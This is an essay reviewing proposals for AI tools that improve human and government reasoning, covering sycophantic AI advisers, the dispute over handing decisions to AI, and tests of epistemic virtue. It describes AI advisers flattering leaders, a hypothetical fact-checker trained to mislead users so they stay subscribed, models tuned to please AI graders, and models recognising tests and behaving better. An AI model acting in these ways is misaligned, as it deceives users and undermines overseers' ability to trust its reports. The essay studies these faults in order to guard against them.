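MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper for Forethought calls for removing rules that make AI needlessly hard to use in government. Vaintrob agrees but also sees dangers in haste. An agency that adopts AI slowly now may have to rush during a crisis, when it has no time to test anything and companies have more bargaining power. Vaintrob therefore recommends approving vetted systems faster, hiring more experts, and keeping to a few strong safeguards, because overstretched agencies will drop burdensome ones when they most need them. Vaintrob also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom companies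 or institutes could lend to the government. These teams would save little time unless officials had arranged their approvals and access to data beforehand.

*The AI Adoption Gap* warns that suppliers could use their position to influence policy or escape oversight, though a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more about the dangers, including policymakers' dependence on AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully operational systems for which agencies gave this information. According to *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece in Dispatches, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts in February 2026 because the company would not let it use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A ministry that relied on a single company's AI adviser could suddenly lose it in such a dispute.

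Finnveden tentatively suggests improving the tools outside government first, where there is less friction, and starting some projects inside AI companies, whose leaders also need good advice. Once the tools work, Finnveden would like a non-partisan agency to use AI to inform government decisions, or to check that other departments' AI systems are truth-seeking. Opposition parties should get powerful AI advisers at about the same time as governments, so that each can check what the other does with them.

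### Whom an adviser serves

Human advisers often flatter leaders because those who bring bad news lose influence. An AI adviser has no career to protect, but it may flatter leaders too if the company that makes it trains it to win users' approval. A president who dislikes one model's answer can also ask another within seconds.

Shulman doubts that many people would buy an AI adviser that openly promised to lie to them. Even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda* ("truth"). But he thinks people might tell themselves that their religion or politics is certainly right, and ask an AI to help them stay faithful to it. Rulers could do the same to a whole country and harm themselves as well. If a regime promoted officials by loyalty score and used AI to raise everyone's score, its next leaders might sincerely believe its propaganda. Shulman hopes that explaining this danger would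 deter some dictators, since few want to be deluded.

An AI adviser can also be too loyal to the person it serves. Forethought wants its tools to help people act as they would on reflection. It is inclined to think that helping people decide better by their own standards is good overall, though it admits that people can endorse decisions that are bad for the world. This view seems right for someone choosing a flat, but it is much less reassuring for a president who calmly reflects and decides to stay in office after his term ends. In Shulman's pandemic example, the adviser appeals to a president's wish to be re-elected, which works because a fast vaccine would have helped both him and the public. When a leader's interests conflict with the public's, the adviser needs some loyalty to people other than its user.

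Shulman argues that automated soldiers and police should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, and that a large majority from several parties should approve the principles they follow. A similar rule could stop an AI adviser from helping to cancel an election. The rule would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when the president, the legislature and the courts may disagree about what is legal. The adviser would offer no protection if it accepted the president's reading of the law, and it would be useless if it refused whenever anybody objected.

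Developers set out principles of this kind in published documents, often called constitutions or model specifications. In 2024, Shulman described how Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language, for example that the AI should not lie or should prefer the response that seeks less power, and then has a model judge which of two possible answers follows a rule better. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November 2026 that the company also trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. These rules address dishonesty and power-seeking by the AI itself more than cases where an AI honestly and obediently helps its user to seize power.

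Finnveden favours publishing the rules an AI is meant to follow, because outsiders can then compare them with what the model does. He would also outlaw paying a developer to make its AI more favourable to the payer. Published rules show only what a company intends, so people would still have to test whether an AI adviser flatters them.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Forethought's briefing tool leaves the decision to its user, because handing decisions over to AI entirely could gradually leave humanity without power. In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making people should hand over to AI.

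The dispute grew after an Axios report on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who described a common view among some Anthropic employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

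Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry. In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry agree because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), stressing that the views were his own.

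Amodei replied on the day of the report. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a dictator could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. He also said that Axios had confused AI governing a society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

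In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of using slogans about human control while building much the same products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman sided with him. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Five days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

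None of these executives publicly defends government by AI. That is weak evidence of what they would do, because they all sell products that automate decisions, and talk of a handover could add to a public backlash against their industry. They seem to disagree mainly about which decisions count as tasks.

Self-driving cars make millions of similar journeys, so researchers can compare accident rates, and the passenger still chooses the destination. A government faces a new pandemic or a nuclear crisis too rarely for anyone to calculate a similar rate for its decisions. It must also choose whose interests to put first, as when closing schools protects the old but harms the young. Statistics could therefore justify letting AI decide which airline passengers to test for a disease, but not whether to close the border.

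Advice can also turn into control without anyone choosing it. Suppose a minister receives 200 AI recommendations a day during an emergency. Spending two minutes on each would take almost seven hours. At ten seconds each, she would finish in about half an hour, but the AI would in effect be making the decisions. Shulman's proposal to publish the advice would add to the pressure to accept it, because a minister who expects blame only for rejecting advice will nearly always accept it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though nobody has formally replaced their governments.

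A minister could keep more control over important decisions by letting AI make routine ones within fixed limits and saving her own time for the few that are hard to reverse. Before an emergency begins, elected officials would have to agree which decisions to leave to AI, since they would have no time to debate this during it.

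## Whether the tools themselves can be trusted

A minister who lets AI make routine decisions needs a way to know whether it makes them well. That is easy when events soon show whether the AI was right. But there is no such check for some of the questions on which the agendas call most strongly for AI help, such as which safety research to fund or whether an AI system can suffer.

### What becomes scarce when AI builds the tools

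In their April 2026 essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden describe how the main obstacle to building these tools has changed. Around 2024, language models weren't good enough. By 2026, they were good enough for many useful tools, but too few people were building them. As AI takes over programming, product design and experiments, that shortage should ease, and anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly.

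Computing power will then be scarce, because automated researchers and their experiments run on it. Adoption will also be scarce, since faster programming doesn't make people trust a tool any sooner. Ground truth is the third scarce input. AI became good at programming partly because a program either works or doesn't, but developers have no comparable signal for whether a philosophical distinction makes an issue clearer.

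Developers can use human judgement instead, but it will become a larger part of the cost. Suppose a tool takes 1,000 hours of programming and 100 hours of expert judgement, paid at the same hourly rate, so that judgement is 9 per cent of the cost. If AI makes the programming a hundred times cheaper and the experts' rate stays the same, judgement will be 91 per cent. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the expert judgement or leave it to another AI system.

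Automation could also take away an advantage that responsible builders now have. A good misinformation tracker needs editors and subject specialists, and a serious newspaper is more likely to employ them than a propagandist is. If AI could do their work, a tracker would need computing power instead, which both can buy.

### How a tool can mislead people unnoticed

Epistemic misalignment means that a tool steers its users away from the truth in ways they cannot detect, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a company might want an AI adviser to help officials decide what society owes to AI systems that may be conscious. The company has no known correct answers to train on, so it trains the adviser to earn higher ratings from users. This works at first, because users can recognise a muddled or irrelevant answer. Once every answer is fluent, the ratings depend more on how satisfying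 an answer feels.

More training can then make the adviser worse. Suppose it writes 1,000 drafts, of which 900 are sound and 100 contain a subtle mistake. The mistaken drafts can be more appealing because they don't have to fit awkward facts, so suppose 30 per cent of them get top marks, compared with 1 per cent of the sound ones. The adviser then learns to imitate 30 mistaken drafts and 9 sound ones. More than three quarters of its examples are mistaken, compared with a tenth of all the drafts. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it.

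Events would soon reveal the flaws of a forecaster trained in the same way, unless its forecasts were for the distant future. They don't reveal flaws in strategic advice either, because a government that chooses one policy towards a rival never sees what the other policies would have led to. A satisfying explanation of the result can therefore survive indefinitely, whether or not it is correct.

The company could ask an existing AI system to judge the adviser's answers, and later use the adviser to judge its successor. The reliability of later judges then depends on whether errors shrink or grow with each generation. If 5 per cent of the first judge's verdicts are wrong and each generation halves the error rate, it soon becomes negligible. If the rate instead grows by a fifth each generation, it reaches 31 per cent after ten generations. Without ground truth, the company couldn't tell which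 was happening.

Wei Dai worries that people may be unable to tell whether an AI is reasoning well about philosophy or just sounds like a philosopher, because they have no agreed account of what makes philosophical reasoning good (a subject called metaphilosophy). Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden share this concern and give the example that humanity might hand the universe over to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreat digital minds that do feel.

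One winning essay in a contest on automating wisdom treated wisdom as partly a store of habits that people cannot easily explain. In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley, a judge of the contest, asked whether anyone should want AI systems whose apparently deep insights people trust without seeing any reasoning behind them. Visible reasoning would help but wouldn't be enough, because the mistaken drafts in the example above would also come with arguments.

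### How an undeserving tool keeps its users

Trust lock-in happens when an undeserving tool keeps the trust it won early because its users rely on it to judge alternatives. For example, a fact-checking assistant might come out a year before any competitor. It is mediocre but better than nothing, so newspapers link to it and schools teach with it. When a more accurate rival appears, people ask the familiar assistant whether to switch. Its developer has trained it to retain subscribers, so its answers emphasize the rival's mistakes. Few people leave, and the rival gets too little money and feedback to improve.

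Suppose a fifth of the assistant's users consider switching each year. If half of them switch, the assistant will have 59 per cent of its original users after five years. If its advice reduces the share who switch from half to a tenth of those considering it, the assistant will still have 90 per cent.

An owner with a political agenda could cause lock-in deliberately, but Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think it may be more likely to happen with a mediocre early tool. They consider lock-in the central danger for misinformation trackers, because a tool that millions of people trust as a guide to what is true has enormous influence. They also worry that whoever has the best tools could stay ahead by using them to gain money or political power, and then using that to get the next ones.

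People now switch chatbots easily, which is a reason to doubt that lock-in will be common. Lock-in would become more plausible if an assistant held years of someone's private history, or if a government built its procedures around one tool's ratings.

### How well AI judges what nobody can score

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about AI's judgement on such questions by testing whether models can recognise good research proposals. If AI is to do much of the work of making AI safe, it will have to choose projects well, and a poor choice can waste months. For the test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people read each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

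Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 or so expected from guessing. Agreement rose to 68 per cent for preferences that they still held with strong confidence afterwards. Baig and colleagues analysed the transcripts and found that 17 per cent of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, 23 per cent from different expectations about what would work, and 21 per cent from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

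For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with it on 60 per cent, or about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from random guessing. Chance could explain the scores of all the other models, the lowest of which was about 41 per cent.

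Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. But the results give no sign that judgement improves automatically as models get better at other things. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a reviewer complains that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, but training on approval would produce this kind of fault.

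Some of the models' mistakes in judging the proposals were of this kind. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated confidence by up to 25 percentage points. When Baig and colleagues showed the models examples of the researchers' preferences, some looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked, which could raise a model's score without making it a better judge of research.

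The researchers' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better, and each researcher picks it 87 per cent of the time, with independent mistakes. Two researchers would agree about 77 per cent of the time, as they did in the test. A model that always picked the better proposal would score only 87 per cent, and a model could score 100 per cent only by reproducing the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers shared a bias, models with the same bias would score higher.

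A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and the models could not search the web. The test is therefore a weak guide to what either could do with more time and sources, though a better one to the quick judgements that a busy official would often ask for.

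Models do much better at research when experiments can measure their success. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems in AI and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power for experiments, although the true advantage could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. However, the models did not have to choose the problems.

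Choosing the problem seems to be harder. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared the newest models with a leading political scientist and found that the models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the researchers' broad directions but matched their concrete approaches much less closely. This comparison measures similarity to human work rather than quality, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

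*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests judgement calls during long research and engineering tasks. The best model scored 59.7 per cent, but an answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders. Guessing at random each time would score 25 per cent, so this result is considerably better than Fable 5's 60 per cent.

In philosophy, the closest thing to an answer key is a large collection of expert opinions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 critiques of positions in subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique separately for how central its target was, how strongly it attacked that target, and how correct and clear it was. These ratings are better to train on than user satisfaction because a clear but false critique gets a low mark for correctness. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper,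 Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines this dataset with two other tests so that developers can track progress in this kind of reasoning. The ratings still come from people, so they would reflect any blind spots the raters share.

Whether work can be tested objectively affects how safely people can give it to AI. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes AI systems that search the literature, propose a fix for one known fault in a model, and test it repeatedly. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective test decides whether the fix works, however persuasive the argument for it is. No such test exists for a theory of consciousness, so people could accept one that is persuasive but mistaken.

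### Tests of epistemic virtue

People can check whether an AI reaches its answers fairly even when they don't know the right answer. Forethought proposes a public set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtue, which includes calibration and resistance to bias and flattery. Developers could train models to do well on the tests, journalists could publish rankings, and users could choose models based on the results.

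A flip test presents the same situation twice and changes one detail that should make no difference. To test whether an AI favours its developer, evaluators might write 200 accounts of a company that hid a data leak and ask the AI whether regulators should investigate. In one version of each account the company is the AI's developer, and in the other it is a competitor. If the AI recommends an investigation in 60 per cent of cases involving its developer and 75 per cent involving the competitor, it favours its developer by 15 percentage points. The evaluators can measure this bias without knowing how many of the cases deserve an investigation.

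To test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, the evaluators would vary the user's stated views instead. One user says she has always supported rent control, another says she has always opposed it, and both ask whether the same study is any good. The AI is being sycophantic if it finds more faults in the study when the conclusion goes against the user's view.

An AI can pass these tests and still be wrong. One that recommended an investigation every time would show no bias, and neither would one that gave both users the same bad assessment of the study. Flip tests also miss bias related to any detail the evaluators haven't thought to vary. A model might recognise a well-known test and behave better than usual, so Forethought suggests changing the test methods from time to time.

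Other tests would cover how an AI expresses itself. Evaluators could score its stated probabilities against outcomes and mark it down for hedging so much that it makes no definite claim. In what Forethought calls "pedantic mode", software would extract every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and check each against sources. Ambiguous answers would lose marks. This mode would suit treaty inspection better than casual questions.

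These tests measure habits that usually help people find the truth. But a company could train a model to display those habits without improving its judgement on a question such as consciousness, so high scores should increase trust in the model's fairness more than in its conclusions.

### Google DeepMind's account of a trustworthy agent

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed a broader standard in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They consider AI systems that pursue knowledge with little human input and change what people and other machines know. They argue that such an agent deserves trust if it has three properties.

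A competent agent should be able to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation, and explain why experts disagree. It should also keep its knowledge consistent as events change. For example, if it learns there is a new pope, it should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's position on particular issues. It also has to judge other agents, since several of them could produce seemingly independent sources for the same false story.

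**Falsifiability.** People should be able to find out where the agent went wrong. It would provide a record of the evidence and tools it used, show how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state what would change its conclusion. For example, an agent that advised against a treaty might state that it would reverse its advice if inspectors could visit sites at a day's notice. A negotiator could then seek that concession.

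**Virtue.** The agent should avoid false statements, admit the limits of its knowledge, and look for evidence against its own views. Current models do this unreliably. They are often overconfident and generally can't correct their own mistakes without outside feedback.

This account is more useful than a demand for accuracy alone, because people can check some of it even when nobody knows the right answer. But falsifiability depends on an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, and a model's written reasoning is sometimes a plausible story that doesn't match how it got there. Researchers are developing methods to inspect a model's internal calculations directly, but these may not work on the largest models or give explanations people can understand.

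Detailed records also take time to read. The paper cites research in which people ignored complicated explanations, or trusted an AI too much just because it had offered one. It suggests letting people view the evidence behind a claim when they want to. That would help a treaty specialist more than a minister who has only ten minutes to read.

### Whether relying on AI weakens people's own reasoning

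All of these checks depend on people who can still reason well without the tool. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* warns of cognitive deskilling, in which people lose abilities they no longer practise. An assistant that anticipates every question might also weaken curiosity, because people would have less reason to notice what they don't know.

It cites two early studies. In *Cognitive ease at a cost*, Stadler and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 91 university students to research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT or Google. Those who used ChatGPT found the task less demanding but gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The study assessed the quality of only one piece of work, done with an early model, and the students may have reasoned as well as ever once they stopped using ChatGPT.

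*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People who had more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people who had more confidence in themselves reported more. Because the study relied on people's own descriptions, it can't establish that AI caused the difference. People may trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less thought.

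A better test measures how people perform once the AI is taken away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) ran this test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, others with a version that gave hints their teachers had helped to design, and the rest without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent, but its users then scored 17 per cent lower than the group without AI in an exam where nobody could use it. The version that gave hints raised practice marks by 127 per cent and largely avoided the later harm.

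This is good evidence that an AI that supplies answers can stop people from learning. It does not show that experienced analysts lose skills they already have, and the practice sessions covered only part of one term. Any gradual loss of judgement among officials might take years to appear, and by then both the tools and the officials' work would have changed.

The results do suggest that design matters. In another experiment by Danry and colleagues (2023), people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI asked them questions than when it explained the answer. But users may find such an assistant tiresome, which gives a company that depends on keeping them a reason to provide the answer straight away. A ministry could more easily preserve some independent judgement by having staff record their own view of every tenth case before reading the AI's. Comparing the two would also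 show where staff and the AI tend to disagree.

### Who should check the tools

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden want outsiders to be able to examine how a tool works and measure what it does. If two fact-checkers disagreed about a massacre, an investigator could follow each one's records to find where they diverged. Such scrutiny would also make building a misleading tool less worthwhile.

The technical side of this is fairly well understood. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* proposes secure digital identities for AI agents, signed records of who produced a piece of content, and logs of what agents asked one another. These would help investigators trace a false claim. But they would not show whether a claim was true, and governments could use them for surveillance. The system would also have large gaps if major companies refused to join.

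Publishing a test can also spoil it, because developers can then train models on it. Sherburn keeps the TasteVal problems secret for this reason, and Baig and colleagues share theirs with AI safety researchers on request. Outsiders must therefore take some of the evaluators' work on trust. Having several evaluators with separate secret tests would reduce this problem, because a model that had learned one test would probably do worse on the others. But the evaluators would need to use different experts and different AI graders, or their agreement might only reflect a shared mistake.

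The builder's motives matter too, because they influence many small design choices that an audit might miss. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden would prefer the builders to serve the public interest, but acknowledge that organisations with such motives seldom have enough computing power. As a compromise, they suggest that charities and universities evaluate tools that richer companies build. This seems the most practical of the remedies, since testing a tool usually costs much less than building one. It works best for faults that evaluators can measure, such as flattery or bad forecasts, and less well for philosophy, where the evaluators lack ground truth just as the builders do.

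Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden therefore also want research into training methods that should lead AI systems towards the truth without being given the correct answers. One possibility is self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with each other, as they have in board games. But the rules of Go determine who wins, and researchers would have to find an equivalent for arguments. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden don't claim to know what it would be.

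### Early adoption and lock-in

The case for building tools early assumes that people will also start using them early, and early use could give a lead to a tool that doesn't deserve it. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden doubt that starting earlier makes bad lock-in more likely, because some tool will be first anyway. If everyone who worried about lock-in waited, someone who didn't worry about it would build the first tool.

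That argument is persuasive when a competitor is about to release a similar tool, but weaker when nobody else is close, because waiting a year might give evaluators time to develop better tests before anyone depends on the tool. What the tool does also matters. People can adopt a forecaster early with little risk, since they will see from its record if it is bad. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden themselves worry that people will adopt AI for philosophical research too easily, before anyone can tell whether it helps.

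Early users can also make it easier to stop using a tool later. A government could sign short contracts, keep its records in a form that other systems can read, and have an independent body compare the tool with its rivals every year. Most importantly, it should not ask the tool for advice on whether to renew the contract.

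## What the agendas would build first, and what has been built

Five groups have written agendas saying which tools they would like built first, and funders have since paid for more than a hundred small projects. But most of the tools widely used outside the field came from companies and civic groups that predate the agendas.

### Five sets of priorities

The first four rows of the table come from MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, Finnveden's 2024 essay, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's paper and the 80,000 Hours profile, all described earlier. The last row combines the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 announcement, *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, with an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast with Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation.

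| Who | Tools named | Intended users | Reason for urgency | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Forecasters, real-time claim checkers, policy advisers, tutors for politicians | Politicians and civil servants | Institutions take years to change, and some chances to act will close early | Leaders meet an intelligence explosion unprepared |
| Finnveden | Forecasters, strategic analysts, tests of AI truthfulness | Leading AI companies and governments | Good or bad reasoning may reinforce itself | Powerful people misjudge the risk of AI takeover |
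| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt | Forecasters, fact-checkers, aids to philosophy, negotiators, treaty inspectors | AI companies, governments, people working on existential risk | A few months could put protection ahead of danger | Society fails to foresee a danger or agree on a response |
| 80,000 Hours | Fact-checkers, forecasters, aids to moral reasoning, negotiators, treaty inspectors | Important institutions, with wide access for everyone else | Decisions that once took years may have to take months | Misunderstanding or failed cooperation leads to catastrophe |
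| Future of Life Foundation (FLF) | Fact-checkers, scenario planners, standards for honest AI reasoning, coordination tools | Leaders and the wider public | Rapid change could disorient decision-makers | Leaders misread events or fail to act together |

Every row includes some forecasting or planning and some way of checking what people or AI systems say. The agendas differ mainly on coordination, which is a large part of the work for Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 80,000 Hours and FLF, while Finnveden's essay is almost entirely about epistemics. The difference partly reflects whether they expect leaders to misjudge the risks or to see them and race anyway. A donor who thinks the heads of AI companies already understand the danger should therefore fund verification before forecasting.

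MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the tools as one measure among many. They want people to agree in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as the day AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each step might seem too small to cause alarm. They also suggest that these researchers soon form a union that could refuse to work for irresponsible companies or governments, since they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

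### Building, measuring and adoption

All five agendas call for more than software, but they differ on what to build first. Finnveden leans towards data and measurement. A good benchmark can give developers a target for years and show companies and governments what AI can do. Finnveden wants to impress those two groups early because they will have the best models first and will make many of the most important decisions. The essay gives less space to helping people trust AI's findings by the right amount, though Finnveden considers that work no less important.

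Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt advise people who already work on a serious problem on how they could prepare their own jobs for automation. They recommend choosing frequent tasks that have clear inputs and outputs and that AI can almost do, then using standard templates and saving examples of good work. They also suggest looking for projects that would take far too much human labour today, such as a database that works out what each new fact implies for its other entries and flags where an organisation might need to rethink its strategy.

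MacAskill and Moorhouse care most about adoption. When they wrote in March 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public. 80,000 Hours tells people who can't program that new projects need someone to make demonstrations, research what users want and keep the organisation running. FLF has mostly paid people to build prototypes.

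The shortages that Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden expect (see the previous section) are a reason to prioritise measurement and adoption. If AI will soon write software cheaply, good tests and willing users will be worth more than another program. But prototypes can show what to measure. For example, Camden residents found one deliberation platform harder to use than Zoom, which a benchmark for AI facilitators would probably not have revealed.

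### How many people should work on this

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested that about 30 per cent of people in the existential-risk field should work on AI applications immediately, and that the share could reasonably rise above half once the applications became important. 80,000 Hours suggested that a few hundred people should do this work.

These figures are hard to compare because one is a share of the field and the other is a number of people. If 1,000 people worked on existential risk, 30 per cent would be 300, which fits the other figure of a few hundred. If 5,000 did, it would be 1,500. The figures also cover different work, because Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include tools aimed at specific dangers, while 80,000 Hours counts only tools for decision-making.

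People still disagree about how useful the next recruit would be. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think each person could direct a great deal of AI labour in an area that few have explored, and that newcomers would get in each other's way less than in politics, where many people compete to influence a few decisions. 80,000 Hours thinks it is hard to tell which projects will help, and that some will achieve very little or even do harm. There are few jobs, so many recruits would have to start something themselves. 80,000 Hours therefore wants people with good judgement who cope well with ambiguity, and it ranks the area below its top priorities. It adds that Forethought's researchers are more optimistic and that it may be underrating the work.

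80,000 Hours has the better argument about builders. Three hundred people can easily work in parallel, but if many of them build similar fact-checkers, they will compete for the same readers. The case for a larger number is stronger for people who join ministries or AI companies, or who test other people's tools, because each institution needs its own staff.

### What funders have paid for

FLF's fellowship ran for 12 weeks, from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It paid each fellow $25,000 to $50,000 and offered a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. FLF planned for fellows to draw up roadmaps, build prototypes and present their work to possible funders, and hoped that some projects would grow into new organisations. In a later reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, one of the writers said that several projects were continuing, in several cases with FLF's support. FLF had not decided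 whether to run more fellowships.

The same reader worried that half the public would see a left-wing bias in any existing AI model and the other half a right-wing one, even if the model were perfectly fair. The reader proposed training a new model for all these projects, with all its training data open to inspection. That might win over some sceptics, but a competitive model would cost far more than any of these projects has received.

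The Cosmos Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, make much smaller grants, of $1,000 to $10,000, and give winners 90 days to build a prototype. Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* introduces the second group, 24 people chosen from hundreds of applications. One project, Hydrangea, labels social media posts whose claims differ from their sources. Another, DeliberationBench, compares AI's effect on people's opinions with the effect of discussion among people who hold different views. Steve Rathje, a psychologist, is trying to make an AI that users enjoy even though it doesn't flatter them. Cosmos had backed more than 100 projects when it announced this group, and 100 grants at the maximum would total $1 million.

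Prizes have mostly rewarded ideas and early designs. AI Impacts awarded prizes for essays on automating wisdom and philosophy, and the Future of Life Foundation set aside about $200,000 for its 2026 competition on mapping evidence.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, scaled back a larger programme before choosing its projects. In its *Request for Proposals*, it planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $1 million. It expected AI companies to fix blatant mistakes themselves but to leave subtler biases that would not drive customers away. Applications closed on 6 February 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would support fewer of the proposals than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes important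 forecasting grants through other funds, including one for transformative AI. Nobody had yet had the money to build the new tools, so the closure is not evidence that they failed.

These sums are small even by 80,000 Hours' standard. If each person cost $150,000 a year, $9 million would employ 60 people for one year, while 300 people would cost $45 million a year. That $45 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the $25 billion that the OpenAI Foundation has committed to AI resilience and curing diseases combined, so a single decision by the foundation could matter more than all the grants so far.

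### Who uses the tools

Community Notes is the clearest success. People read it on X every day, and other networks have imitated it. X began testing it three years before Forethought published its project ideas, so the agendas didn't lead to it. But AI systems now write some of the notes, which was one of the hopes expressed in the agendas.

Polis also has users with no connection to the field, such as the residents of Bowling Green. Most of them use it for only one consultation, so its regular users are the organisers. Governments use AI much more widely, but mostly for routine work.

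Most of the other tools in the agendas are still experiments or designs. Thousands of people have tried the Habermas Machine in studies, but it has no known regular users. Rhetoric highlighters, reliability ratings, AI delegates for secret bargaining and confidential treaty inspectors are at an earlier stage. The fellowship and the small grants have produced prototypes, but their funders' announcements don't include user numbers. Many of these projects are little more than a year old, so low use reflects their age more than their quality.

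Forecasting is harder to classify. It has professional users, and AI systems now compete with the best humans in public contests, but people in the field disagree about whether it improves anyone's decisions. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good, had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The movement can point to lives saved by malaria nets and hens no longer kept in cages, but the critic had seen no comparable case of a forecast leading to a demonstrably better decision, and suspected that donors kept funding forecasting because it had become part of the movement's culture.

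The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* (2026) that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior American national-security officials, and informed research at American and British agencies. Most of the details are confidential. One public example is the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks, which helped persuade Coefficient Giving to fund better AI benchmarks. The chief executive also conceded that the impact had been "far from the dream" and that it was hard to match forecasts to what decision-makers need. The most useful forecasts are often conditional, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk of a cyberattack.

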